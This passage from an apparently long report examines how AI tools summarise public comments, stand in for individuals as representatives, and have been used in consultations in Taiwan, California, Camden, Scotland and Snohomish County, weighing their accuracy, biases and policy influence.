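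One comment came from a convenience-store worker who feared that perishable food would spoil if shops had to keep a fixed number of items on display. One model labeled the theme as inventory waste, and the others labeled it as the burden or impact on small businesses. Each label is reasonable, but an official who saw only a table of themes would learn about the worry over spoiled food only from the first model.

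The 1.4 per cent figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the researchers had to decide how similar two labels must be to count as the same theme. When they gave the models a list of 17 categories written by nutrition experts, full agreement rose to 29.9 per cent. Najera and colleagues think the list hid differences of interpretation instead of resolving them. Even with the list, the models' average accuracy ranged from 41 to 70 per cent when identifying themes, but stayed above 90 per cent when identifying support or opposition. A government that tests models only on support or opposition could therefore be badly overconfident about how well they identify themes. Najera and colleagues suggest running several models and having people read the comments on which the models disagree.

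*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that LLM summaries under-represent minority opinions, and measured the gap on two questions with 1,000 opinions each. Participants said whether their opinion differed from most people's, and a small model trained on human ratings scored, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represented each opinion. Opinions that participants considered unusual scored up to 0.08 lower than the rest on the question about tariffs, and about 0.02 lower on the question about how AI changes people's lives.

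The minority gap of 0.08 is larger than the 0.07 difference in overall quality between the best and worst of the 18 models tested. When the researchers compared randomly chosen groups of opinions, the difference was at most 0.002, so the minority gap is unlikely to be an accident of group size. They also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as the claim that tariffs help restart conversations about race, and these scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on average. Most of the people who wrote them didn't see themselves as a minority, so organisers who invite minorities to come forward would miss many of them.

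The scoring model's scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48), so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The summaries stopped improving once the models had about 100 opinions, so a million comments may not produce a proportionately better summary.

Translation may add to the problem. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) cites evidence that LLMs may represent content less faithfully in languages with little training text. If so, a worldwide consultation could lose the most detail from the people who already have the least influence over AI.

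### Two ways of asking what people want from AI

In late 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, ran two very large studies of public hopes and fears about AI. *What 81,000 people want from AI* is based on interviews that a version of Claude conducted with users of the chatbot. Anthropic (2026) reports the first results of its Public Record, a survey of Americans by the polling company YouGov.

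| | AI interviews | Public Record |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries, speaking 70 languages | 51,993 US residents aged 16 and over |
| Dates | One week in December | 1 November to 11 December |
| Recruitment | Open invitation to Claude users | YouGov's online panel, weighted to match the population |
| Hopes | An open question with follow-ups | Choose three from a list of 17 |
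| Fears | An open question with follow-ups | Rate worry about 20 possible harms |

Researchers set the goals, and Claude drafted questions for them to revise. Claude then interviewed each person for 10 to 15 minutes, asking these questions and adapting its follow-ups to the answers. Afterwards, it sorted the transcripts into categories. Anthropic (2025) had tested the method on 1,250 professionals, and about 97 per cent felt that the conversation had captured their thoughts well. But the company acknowledged that people may answer differently when they know an AI is interviewing them about AI.

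### What the interviews found

Claude assigned each person's main hope to one category. The largest, at 18.8 per cent, was "professional excellence", which covers people who want AI to take over routine tasks so they can do more valuable work. Personal transformation followed at 13.7 per cent, then help with managing life at 13.5 per cent and more free time at 11.1 per cent.

People raised an average of 2.3 concerns each. The most common were unreliable answers (26.7 per cent), jobs and the economy (22.3) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9). About 67 per cent viewed AI positively overall, and 81 per cent said AI had already taken a step towards what they hoped for.

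The main advantage of an interview is that the interviewer can ask why. Many people began by talking about productivity, then gave a different reason when Claude asked what being more productive would make possible. A white-collar worker in Colombia, for example, valued AI's help at work because it left them time to cook with their mother. The interviews also show that the same person can have both hopes and fears about AI. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it.

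But a follow-up question can also help create the answer. If someone says she wants to automate her email and is asked what that would enable, she may mention her family because it seems a better answer than more email. Revel and Pénigaud's point that people partly construct their preferences when asked applies to chatbots as much as to pollsters.

The headline also depends on how the researchers group the categories. Anthropic puts managing life, free time and financial independence together and concludes that about a third of people want to make room for life. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* likewise concludes that people want their lives back. Anthropic's grouping is defensible, but so is putting financial independence with professional excellence and entrepreneurship, in which case work and money account for 37 per cent, and managing life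 and free time for 25.

The study's most serious limitation is that the participants already used Claude and chose to answer an invitation from the company that makes it. More volunteers wouldn't fix this, because people who avoid AI would still be missing. About 23,000 participants lived in North America and 15,000 in Western Europe, together nearly half the total, while only about 2,000 lived in sub-Saharan Africa. The interviewer also asked about hopes before concerns, which may have made the answers more positive. The study is very useful for learning about people's reasons and experiences, but its percentages describe only the volunteers.

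### What the survey found

In the Public Record survey, 48 per cent of Americans put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI. Helping people with disabilities came second, at 36 per cent. The most common fear was job loss, at 64 per cent, followed by people becoming unable to think for themselves (56 per cent) and misinformation (52 per cent). Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried", so the figures for fears include a lot of mild concern.

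About 71 per cent wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans. When asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47 per cent put legal liability for AI companies among their top three choices and 44 per cent chose putting safety before growth.

Only 15 per cent of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Nineteen per cent trusted state and local government, and 20 per cent each trusted the federal government and international bodies. Independent experts were trusted most, at 43 per cent. This matters for any AI company that plans to collect the public's wishes and carry them out itself, because most people don't trust it to carry them out.

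The survey also shows that a sample of users can be misleading. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54 per cent worried about job loss, compared with 70 per cent of those who never used it. But on regulation, the heaviest users held almost the same views as everyone else. Volunteers' views may therefore be close to the public's on some questions but not others, and a broader survey is needed to find out which.

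Weighting makes the sample resemble the American population by state, age, gender, education and race. The national margin of error is 0.6 percentage points, but this covers only chance variation in who was sampled, not errors due to question wording or to differences between people who join online panels and people who don't. The survey also leaves out everyone outside the United States, about 96 per cent of humanity.

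### Why the answers differ

Concern about jobs and the economy came up in 22 per cent of the interviews, but 64 per cent of the survey's respondents were worried about job loss. Part of the gap may exist because the interviews were with Claude users and the survey was of the public. People also tick many worries on a list that they wouldn't bring up themselves. The interview figure is therefore closer to the share of people who are already thinking about a concern, while the survey figure includes those who share it once somebody mentions it.

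Curing disease led the survey's list of hopes, but the interview category that includes it, solving society's problems, accounted for only 9.4 per cent. The interviewer asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" This invites a personal answer, and most healthy people don't need a cure for cancer themselves. The survey, by contrast, offered cures as an option and let people choose three hopes. So these results don't show that Americans care about disease while Claude users around the world care about their careers.

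A ranked list of hopes also doesn't show which trade-offs people would accept. Almost everyone would like AI to cure diseases if it meant giving nothing up. A government or developer needs to know what people would give up for cures, such as medical privacy, or how much extra risk they would accept to get them sooner. In the survey, 27 per cent included slowing AI development for safety among their top three actions, but the published results don't show how many would still want this if it delayed a cancer treatment by five years. A better question would describe two realistic policies, including their drawbacks, and ask people to choose between them.

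### A thousand people in many countries

Global Dialogues, a project of the Collective Intelligence Project, combines features of both designs. The organisation regularly recruits about 1,000 people from dozens of countries and asks them online about AI. They answer fixed questions, write replies to open ones and vote on some of the other participants' replies. Researchers can then look for replies with support across regions, ages or religions, much as Polis identifies statements with support across opinion groups.

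This design reaches people who don't use Claude, and the organisation can repeat its questions to see whether opinions change as AI does. It also lets participants react to answers that researchers wouldn't have thought to list. But a sample of 1,000 people from 50 countries would average only 20 per country. The whole sample can reveal a view that is common across the world, but 20 people are far too few to show what people in Kenya or Brazil want. People without internet access can't take part.

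## Can an AI system stand in for a person?

An AI mediator can read thousands of opinions in minutes, but people still have to write them, read the drafts and come back as the discussion develops. Low and colleagues argue that human attention therefore limits how many decisions anyone can take part in. Their platform, Habermolt, uses AI representatives to try to get around this limit. These systems predict a particular person's position or argue it for them.

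To build an AI representative, a developer needs information about the person. This may be only their age, sex and politics, or it may include past choices, survey answers or the transcript of a long interview. The developer then puts the information into an LLM's prompt with an instruction to answer as that person would, or trains the model on many people's answers so that it learns how such information relates to opinions. The output can be a vote, a ranking or a written argument. The Habermas Machine's reward model also predicts people's rankings, but only after they have written their views on the question, whereas a representative may have to answer a question its user has never thought about.

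### How Habermolt works

A new Habermolt user chats with an agent, which asks about their values and keeps notes on the answers. On a schedule the user sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it rates its notes as sufficient. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences, ranks the group statements that agents have proposed, and may propose one itself. The Schulze method picks the winner. When a new statement arrives, the software puts it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next check in, so users don't have to be online at the same time.

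Users can also send their agent to a particular deliberation, and it interviews them on the topic first. They can edit its notes, opinions and rankings at any time. Once a week, the platform emails each user their agent's action that an LLM rates as most likely to misrepresent them. By May 2026, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations.

Low and colleagues found that agents working from their notes alone produced less varied opinions than those written after a topic interview. On a scale where 1 means the same content, opinions in the same deliberation had an average similarity of 0.745 without an interview and 0.649 with one. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran on outside software, probably with a wider range of models, were about as similar, at 0.747, and longer notes didn't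 make opinions more distinctive. The most likely explanation is that LLMs fall back on a standard answer when the notes don't settle the question. But only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. Similar opinions can also still be accurate, and Low and colleagues didn't measure how often an agent's opinion matched what its user thought.

Low and colleagues also had two LLM judges compare ten ways of producing a group statement. Habermolt's own method came first for representing the agents' opinions, but the judges gave it only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on the result. They gave a single LLM told to be specific 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't be both highly representative and highly practical. But the judges disagreed about this. One preferred the specific statement to a plain LLM summary in 26 per cent of clear comparisons and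 the other in 87 per cent, so the trade-off may depend heavily on the judge.

Only eight of the 91 users whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted opinions revised one. Those who asked for changes often wanted to tone down a claim, for example from "essential" to "supporting", and one couldn't understand what the agent had written in their name. The other 83 users may have been satisfied with their agents' opinions, or may never have read them. A correction can also update the agent's notes, but it doesn't change opinions the agent has already submitted in similar deliberations, so users whose agents join the most deliberations have the most to correct.

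### Two earlier experiments

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, work they first presented in 2023, asked what would make a representative faithful. They decided that it need not copy the person's words, as long as the group reaches an equally good outcome. In simplified form, they measure its failure as:

gap = max over τ of | E[Q(outcome with the person)] − E[Q(outcome with the representative)] |

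Here τ is a procedure for making the decision, Q is how much the participants value the outcome, and E is the average over chance. A perfect representative has a gap of zero under every procedure considered.

A test of the idea used data from 2,290 people in the UK who had used the Habermas Machine. Models replaced people only in critiquing the draft statement, and they could read the opinion each person had already written. Revised statements based on trained models' critiques were about as acceptable to participants as those based on real critiques, while those based on untrained models' critiques were clearly less acceptable.

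But these were a model's estimates of acceptability, since no participants rated the new statements. When an LLM compared the statements instead, replacing one person's critique made little difference even if the replacement was poor, probably because the mediator tends to ignore unusual critiques. This is a weakness in the definition, because any representative of a person will seem faithful if the procedure ignores that person. Jarrett and colleagues intended their models for testing procedures before real use, and did not recommend them as substitutes for people.

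*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tested whether LLMs could predict people's choices between policies. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of Lula and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six LLMs on the choices of half the volunteers, then had them predict the other half's choices from traits such as age, education and political views. The best model was right 76.7 per cent of the time and three others about 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The models were usually more accurate than the assumption that people on the left always choose Lula's proposals and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's.

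Predictions also improved estimates of the whole group's preferences. The choices of a random 5 per cent of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the variation in the proposals' popularity. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining volunteers raised this to about 75 per cent. But a model given only a few traits has to give the same answer for everyone who shares them, so this is closer to polling than to representing individuals. All six models were more accurate for liberals and for college-educated people. Gudiño and colleagues concluded that LLMs were not ready for a full system of this kind.

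### How well can a model predict one person?

Later studies gave models far more information. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used an AI voice interviewer to interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a major survey of American attitudes. The study removed questions that overlapped substantially with the information given to the model.

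| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| The most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People's own answers are only 79.5 per cent consistent, so that is a more sensible target than 100. An earlier version of the study reported 85 per cent accuracy, but *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) explains that this was the model's score divided by people's consistency. By that calculation, the 72.8 per cent in the table becomes 92 per cent, but giving everyone the most common answer would score 75.

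In a harder test, Peng and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared its answers with that person's in 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the two was only 0.20, where 1 would be perfect. On a measure of how close its answers were to the person's, the model scored 74.8 per cent when given all the earlier answers and 74.6 per cent when given only demographic details. The simulations estimated a group's average answer about as well as a survey of ten people would. Newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

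The two studies' results probably differ because the General Social Survey's questions are mostly about settled attitudes, and many resemble others that participants had answered, while Peng and colleagues chose many new situations. A vote on an unfamiliar policy seems closer to their test, where correlations were lower for political outcomes than for others. Even in the study by Park and colleagues, using interviews and surveys to predict what people would do in economic games with real money worked no better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice.

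### Too alike and too different

*Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes two further problems that Wang and colleagues had identified in models that answer as members of a demographic group. One is misportrayal, where the model's answers reflect what outsiders think of the group more than what its members say about themselves. The other is flattening, where the model gives members of the group nearly the same view. The simulated answers in Peng and colleagues' study varied less than the real ones on 154 of 164 outcomes, despite all the personal information. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) found that even its best fine-tuned model kept only half the spread of human answers.

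*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that models exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explain about 10 per cent of the real variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. This is compatible with the previous finding. If a model gives nearly all conservatives one answer and nearly all liberals another, it shrinks the differences within each group and makes politics seem to explain much more than it does.

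People who disagree with their own side would be the first to disappear. This would be especially harmful in a system that uses bridging, because their votes help show which proposals both sides could support. Basing simulations on richer information about each person reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the study by Park and colleagues, the average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 among the real people, 0.57 in simulations based on demographics, and 0.38 in simulations based on interviews and surveys.

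### Why lopsided errors matter most

Suppose 1,000 people have to decide whether AI companions must suggest human company to lonely users, and 520 are in favour. Their representatives vote for them and sometimes get it wrong.

| Errors | Supporters counted in favour | Opponents counted in favour | Measured support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of both sides | 416 | 96 | 51.2% |
| 25% of supporters, 15% of opponents | 390 | 72 | 46.2% |

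The representatives are wrong about 20 per cent of people in both cases, but the majority survives in the first and loses in the second. If *p* is true support, *a* is the error rate for supporters and *b* is the rate for opponents, then on average:

measured support = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

When *a* and *b* are equal and below 50 per cent, errors shrink the majority's lead but reverse it only by chance. If the errors are independent, this 52 per cent majority would be overturned about one time in six with 1,000 people, and almost never with a million. But a larger population doesn't correct the bias that arises when *a* and *b* differ.

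Such errors do occur. Peng and colleagues found that their simulations rated hiring algorithms as more acceptable, and online ad targeting as less intrusive, than the real people did. In a vote on regulating AI, errors in that direction would favour AI companies. Park and colleagues found almost no overall lean to the left or right, but the average answer to a question was still typically off by 0.16 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question that divides people almost evenly, that would be about eight percentage points, more than enough to turn a 52 per cent majority into a minority.

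An organiser could estimate *a* and *b* by asking a random sample of real people the same question, then correct the total. But this sample would already be a poll, and no one could learn from the corrected total whether their own representative had voted wrongly.

### Better than silence?

The best argument for AI representatives is that many people now have no say at all. A nurse who works nights and looks after her children won't spend three weekends in an assembly. It may be unfair to compare her representative with her own considered judgement, because without the representative her views might not be heard at all. Gudiño and colleagues add that elections make people choose between bundles of policies. A representative could back one candidate's health policy and another's tax policy.

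This argument is weaker if AI representatives work worst for the people who are most often left out. Peng and colleagues found lower accuracy for people with less education and income. Park and colleagues combined interviews with surveys and found much smaller gaps between groups, no larger than the gaps in how consistently people in those groups gave their own answers. A two-hour interview is hard for people with little time, but a shorter one might be enough. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent.

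Deliberation is supposed to improve people's opinions as well as count them, so better predictions wouldn't answer the objection that a person who didn't take part hasn't changed their mind. On Habermolt, the agents read one another's opinions while their users are away. A user who later reads the winning statement may reconsider, but Low and colleagues acknowledge that the platform can't yet show whether this happens or why. A developer could have the model predict what the nurse would think after a good discussion, which would be a small version of Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. She could check that prediction only by having the discussion herself.

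She also hasn't consented to the result. Habermolt's users agree to the general arrangement, but they may not know about most of the deliberations their agents join. Members of parliament also vote without asking each constituent, but they must defend their votes in public and can lose their seats. The right to edit an agent's opinion is a weak substitute for that accountability when over 90 per cent of users never use it. If an organiser filled in the views of people who had never signed up, those people wouldn't have agreed even to the general arrangement.

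For decisions that bind people, an AI representative would be easier to defend if it told the person it represents which few questions they were likely to care about and asked for ten minutes of their time. Habermolt's topic interviews already come close to this.

### Practising on recorded voices

AI models of people can also help users learn to find agreement themselves. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, used AI voice interviews to ask 90 US residents about the minimum wage and whether companies should favour domestic job applicants. Users of their platform, also called Agora, write a policy and see 90 avatars lined up by how strongly a model predicts each interviewee would support it. Clicking an avatar plays 60 to 90 seconds of that person explaining their experiences and reasons in their own voice. Users then revise the policy and watch the avatars move.

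The predictions matched the interviewees' stated positions on the two original policies 82 per cent of the time. Those positions were easier to predict than the ones the tool has to predict in use, because the AI interviewer had asked about both topics directly. Ravi and colleagues didn't check the predictions for policies that users wrote. Still, a wrong prediction here only misleads someone who is practising, since the tool doesn't vote on anyone's behalf.

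In a randomised study of 44 students, some used the full platform, including the voices, and others saw only how predicted support was distributed. Students with the full version rated their understanding of other people's perspectives 0.82 standard deviations higher. Their policies also acknowledged opposing views more often, scoring 0.59 out of 1 compared with 0.31 for the other group. Both groups' policies ended with about 70 to 75 per cent predicted support. One student without access to the voices described reaching that level by adding words that would "mask the meaning of the statement". The study was small and did not test whether hearing the voices made students better at reaching agreement with real people.

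## What happened when governments used these tools?

Agora's users wrote policies only for practice, but Taiwan's 2015 public consultation about Uber concerned rules that would affect taxi drivers' incomes and Uber's future in the country.

### Uber in Taiwan

vTaiwan, a project launched by the civic technology group g0v, asked the public how the government should regulate UberX, a disputed service in which drivers without taxi licences carried passengers in private cars. Shareable describes a four-week Polis survey with 3,000 participants, who volunteered and so may not have been representative of the population. *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?* by nishio quotes one of the statements that opposing groups agreed on. It had 95 per cent support and urged the government to make taxis match Uber's quality.

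The survey gave the people involved an agenda to respond to. A transport ministry official came to a meeting in August 2015 to give the government's position, and Uber came to answer its critics, according to the transcript, archive.tw's *UberX consultation on private vehicle*. The ministry therefore had to respond to the public's proposals but didn't have to adopt them.

Audrey Tang, who helped launch vTaiwan as a cabinet adviser and later became a minister, said the consensus was that Uber had to pay taxes, display its registration prominently and provide proof of insurance. Tang added that UberX had not yet met these conditions. But on the website of PDIS, Tang's government office, Tang says that vTaiwan "successfully resolved" the issues around Uber.

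The dispute went on for years. In December 2016, according to the Taipei Times (2016), the transport ministry was still demanding that Uber accept regulation, pay tax and pay for insurance. That month, parliament raised the maximum fine for illegal passenger services to NT$25 million (about $780,000), more than 160 times the old maximum. Fortune (2016) reported that Uber had already received fines for 465 violations. Uber says that the industry became regulated in 2017 and that Uber now operates legally through rental-car companies. Tan (2019), a former transport minister, criticised a further "Uber clause" two years later.

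The ministry's demands closely match the vTaiwan consensus. But a transport ministry would probably make the same demands of any unlicensed taxi company, so the match doesn't show that the consultation changed the law. To find out whether it did, someone would have to compare the final rules with what the ministry had planned before the survey. The consultation may still have helped by showing that people who liked Uber also wanted it to pay tax and carry insurance.

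vTaiwan became less important after its early years. It relied on volunteers, and ministries had no general duty to bring it questions or act on its results. Polis still worked as well as before, so the decline suggests that good software can't keep a consultation alive without interested officials. Tired volunteers could also explain part of it.

### Taiwan's assembly on AI and information

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs commissioned a university to hold an online Deliberative Poll in March 2024, with help from Stanford, on how large platforms should use AI to protect the integrity of information. The organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random mobile numbers and received 1,760 valid replies. From these they chose people to match the population by age, gender and region. They also recruited people who work in digital industries. In total, 447 people took part in 44 small groups.

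The response rate was below 1 per cent, so people with an interest in AI were probably over-represented, even if members matched the population in age and home region. Software ran the discussions, so the organisers didn't need to find 44 human moderators. According to a report on the assembly by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, the platform set the speaking order, limited speaking times, encouraged quiet members and produced live transcripts. It didn't write a group statement.

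In *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, Liu (2024) reports that about 85 per cent of participants supported stronger self-regulation by platforms. About 89 per cent wanted platforms to use new technology to identify AI-generated content, only 2.6 percentage points more than before the discussion. Some participants also called for strict government standards and heavy fines.

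The ministry had promised only that the assembly's views would be "important references" for AI policy. Within months, Taiwan had a new law against fraudulent advertising, the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which took effect on 31 July 2024. Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* explains that platforms must label advertisements, name who published and paid for them, and report each year on what they removed. The ministry designated four foreign companies that had to comply, according to Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan*.

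The cabinet had already proposed a draft of the law when the ministry wrote up the assembly's results, and the ministry says only that the results "correspond to" this draft. *Taiwan Counters FIMI* (Yu, 2024) dates the government's and parliament's shift towards fighting fraud to 2022. The assembly had also discussed information integrity in general, a much broader subject than fraudulent advertising. It may have strengthened support for the law, but the published results don't show that it changed any clause.

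The law's effect is also uncertain. In early July 2024, Meta promised the ministry it would work to prevent fraud on its advertising platform, but the Taipei Times (2024) complained that many fraudulent advertisements followed. The Diplomat's *How Taiwan Is Trying to Defend Its Democracy From Mis and Disinformation* (2025) quotes Tang as saying that deepfake advertisements had disappeared from Facebook in Taiwan since the law passed, but Tang gave no figures. An independent count of fraudulent advertisements before and after the law could test the claim.

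### Open invitations in Kentucky and California

Some governments have invited everybody instead of choosing participants by lottery. In 2025, local leaders in Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to ask residents what they wanted for the area's long-term future. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, supplied an LLM tool that sorted the residents' statements by topic and summarised where people agreed. The leaders wanted to use the results in their planning.

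The question was so broad that the effects of the answers are hard to trace. If a later plan includes better roads or more restaurants, planners may have added them because of the consultation, or may have intended to include them anyway. Boehmer and colleagues tested PROSE on the residents' comments but didn't measure what the local government did with those comments.

California runs a permanent programme called Engaged California. The state launched it in February 2025 with a consultation on helping victims of the Los Angeles wildfires, then used it to ask state employees how to make government more efficient. In May 2026, it invited every resident to say how AI was affecting their work and what the state should do. GovTech reports that the state is using AI to turn the answers into policy recommendations.

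Engaged California's *What we heard* reports over 2,700 participants. Their comments are a lot to read, but they make up only about seven in every 100,000 Californians. People who care strongly about AI were presumably more likely to answer, although the state says it worked to reach diverse groups. A planned second phase partly corrects for this. Digital Watch's *California expands digital democracy platform for AI policy debate* describes it as live forums with a smaller, representative group. The questionnaire closed on 2 July, and the state then began small-group discussions.

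California's promises about how it will use residents' feedback on AI are encouraging but vague. The Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI* says the exercise is "not just another comment box that disappears into the void". The launch statement from Governor Newsom's office (2026) says the feedback will "inform and guide" policy leaders. Neither statement commits officials to answer specific recommendations by a set date, so a resident whose idea is not adopted may never learn why. It is too early to expect a new law or budget from the exercise, but the state could already publish a test of whether the AI's recommendations reflect what people wrote.

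### A trial in Camden

Demos, a British think tank, is trying to combine an open invitation with deliberation in a €1 million trial called Waves. The trial's first partner was Camden Council in London, where the question for residents was what would matter most to them if they or someone they loved needed care and support in the future.

More than 1,200 residents answered in the first phase. Demos then chose 41 of them at random, balanced to reflect Camden's population, for three online sessions. The balancing could correct for differences in age or background, but everyone in the pool had already chosen to answer a question about social care. In the third phase, Demos took the group's ideas back to residents in general, which was a sensible way to let a large group check a small one's work. The 41 were then to meet again and reach conclusions.

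The sessions used Zoom and PSi, an online discussion platform. A trained facilitator led some conversations, while in others participants mostly ran the discussion themselves and the software prompted anyone who hadn't spoken. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that between 83 and 93 per cent of participants felt they had opportunities to share their ideas in these sessions. But some groups sat in silence at first, and one participant described two others who "hardly said a word". Several people found 10 to 15 minutes without a facilitator too long. Participants also wanted to see one another during the audio-only discussions.

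Demos is open about these problems and says it is still unclear whether deliberation can work without human facilitators. A firmer answer would require comparing how much people spoke, learned and changed their minds with and without a facilitator. Demos also doesn't say what Camden had promised to do with the conclusions, and it reports no change to the council's care services or budget. The second trial, in South Staffordshire, was about to begin when Demos wrote its account.

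### Sorting responses in the UK

Consult, the UK government's tool for analysing consultation responses, is used after the public has submitted them. When the Scottish Government tried it on a consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures, it matched responses to themes well enough for a first pass.

British courts expect a public body that consults people to consider their responses conscientiously before it decides, whether or not it uses software to analyse them. The Scottish Government later introduced a bill to regulate the procedures, but officials could have drawn the same conclusions from a manual analysis. The accuracy tests don't show whether Consult changed the policy. A government could test the tool's influence by giving one team of officials Consult's analysis and another a manual one, then comparing their recommendations.

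### An assembly without AI

Residents of Snohomish County, in Washington state, deliberated about AI without using it, which makes the county a useful comparison. In July 2025, the county council voted 3–1 to support a civic assembly (or citizens' assembly) on how the county government should use AI. Civic Genius, a programme of the National Civic League, organised the assembly. The organisers mailed 15,000 invitations and used a tool called Panel to choose 40 residents by lottery from those who replied. They paid each participant $500 for about 40 hours of work over three weekends and provided childcare.

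Software otherwise had a small role. Participants edited proposals on screens and voted anonymously on their phones, but eight human facilitators guided the conversations. None of the published accounts mentions an AI tool in the deliberation. Participants heard from experts in technology and law, acted out scenes such as a 911 caller struggling with an AI operator, and stuck notes on one another's proposals.

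*Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) reports that the assembly passed 35 of more than 50 recommendations, each of which needed 80 per cent support. Members wanted humans to make all final decisions, staff to disclose when they used AI to answer emails, and the county to create an oversight board. A proposal to use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace whole departments or types of job, failed with 79 per cent, which is one vote short if all 29 remaining members voted. An 80 per cent rule ensures broad agreement, but it also lets any six of 29 members block a proposal.

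Some members complained that the organisers had limited the discussion too much. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) quotes one who felt that facilitators dismissed concerns about the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote their own recommendations, which the facilitators eventually agreed to add as an appendix. Members also wanted to question county employees, but the county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. Organisers therefore still have power over the agenda when humans facilitate, though here the members could argue with them.

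The council's promise was more specific than California's. HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026) said the public could expect the council to say which proposals it would and wouldn't implement, and why. Assembly members were due to present their report on 8 July 2026. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reported that the council had recognised their work within days of that date. This recognition didn't mean that the council had adopted the recommendations. Council member Jared Mead hoped to pass as many as possible but expected that the council couldn't adopt them all.

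### Does a promise to respond matter more than the software?

The cases vary in both the authority's promise and the role of the software:

| Case | What the authority promised | Role of the software | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| vTaiwan, 2015 | Officials attended and gave a response | Polis found common ground | Higher fines in 2016 and regulation in 2017, after a long dispute |
| Taiwan, 2024 | To treat the results as "important references" | Ran the discussions | A fraud law that the cabinet had already drafted |
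| Bowling Green | To use the results in planning | Polis collected votes and an LLM summarised | Hard to trace |
| Engaged California, AI and work | To let the results inform policy | AI helps draft recommendations | None yet |
| Camden | Not stated in Demos's account | Hosted discussions and nudged quiet members | None yet |
| Scottish consultation | A legal duty to consider responses | AI sorted responses by theme | A bill, with no sign that the tool affected it |
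| Snohomish | To explain which proposals it would adopt | Lottery and voting, with no AI | Recognition of the assembly's work |

None of these cases shows that better software led to a different decision. Ireland's assembly on abortion also had no AI mediator, but it led to a constitutional change after parliament had agreed to consider and respond to its recommendations. So an assembly can influence law without AI if institutions are ready to act on its work.

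It's harder to show that the promise itself leads to action. Taiwan's 2024 assembly had a weak promise, and a law followed within months. Snohomish had a stronger one, but no policy change was reported in the first days after its presentation. In both Taiwanese cases that ended in legislation, officials already wanted to act. Willing officials are also more likely to make promises, so a promise may predict action without causing it.

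A promise to respond is still useful even if it doesn't change the decision. If Snohomish's council rejects the oversight board, residents can ask for the explanation they were promised. Californians have no comparable way to tell whether officials considered and rejected a proposal or never read it. To test whether promises also affect decisions, a group of councils could use the same software and ask similar questions, and half of them, chosen at random, would commit to replying to every recommendation by a fixed date. Each council should publish its existing plans first so that evaluators can see what changed.

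### Who writes the reports

Most accounts of these projects come from people with a reason to want them to succeed. Tang helped launch vTaiwan, the digital ministry commissioned the 2024 assembly, and Demos runs Waves. Barrett and Greene's *A new way to hear from the public*, a very favourable article about Snohomish, was produced in partnership with a company whose chief executive had spoken to the assembly. Even KNKX, which reported participants' complaints, had helped prompt the assembly with its earlier stories, and its reporter took questions from members.

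This can affect what the accounts emphasise, though it doesn't make them false. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, an announcement of an event with the organisers, says that 40 residents deliberated in Snohomish. Barrett and Greene report that 32 people came on the first day and 29 helped to write the final recommendations. More than a quarter of the people selected were therefore missing from the final stage, which may have made the group less representative.

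The choice of cases creates a further bias. Governments that volunteer for these trials are probably more willing to listen than most, and those that ignore their residents' advice have little reason to say so. The Carnegie Endowment calls the wider field of projects on AI and democracy "fragmented, and boutique", which also makes failures easy to miss. Snohomish's organisers did arrange for an outside body, the Federation for Innovation in Democracy, to evaluate the process. A public register would also help if governments had to list each consultation before it began, with what they had promised and when they would reply.

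## Has public input changed how AI systems behave?

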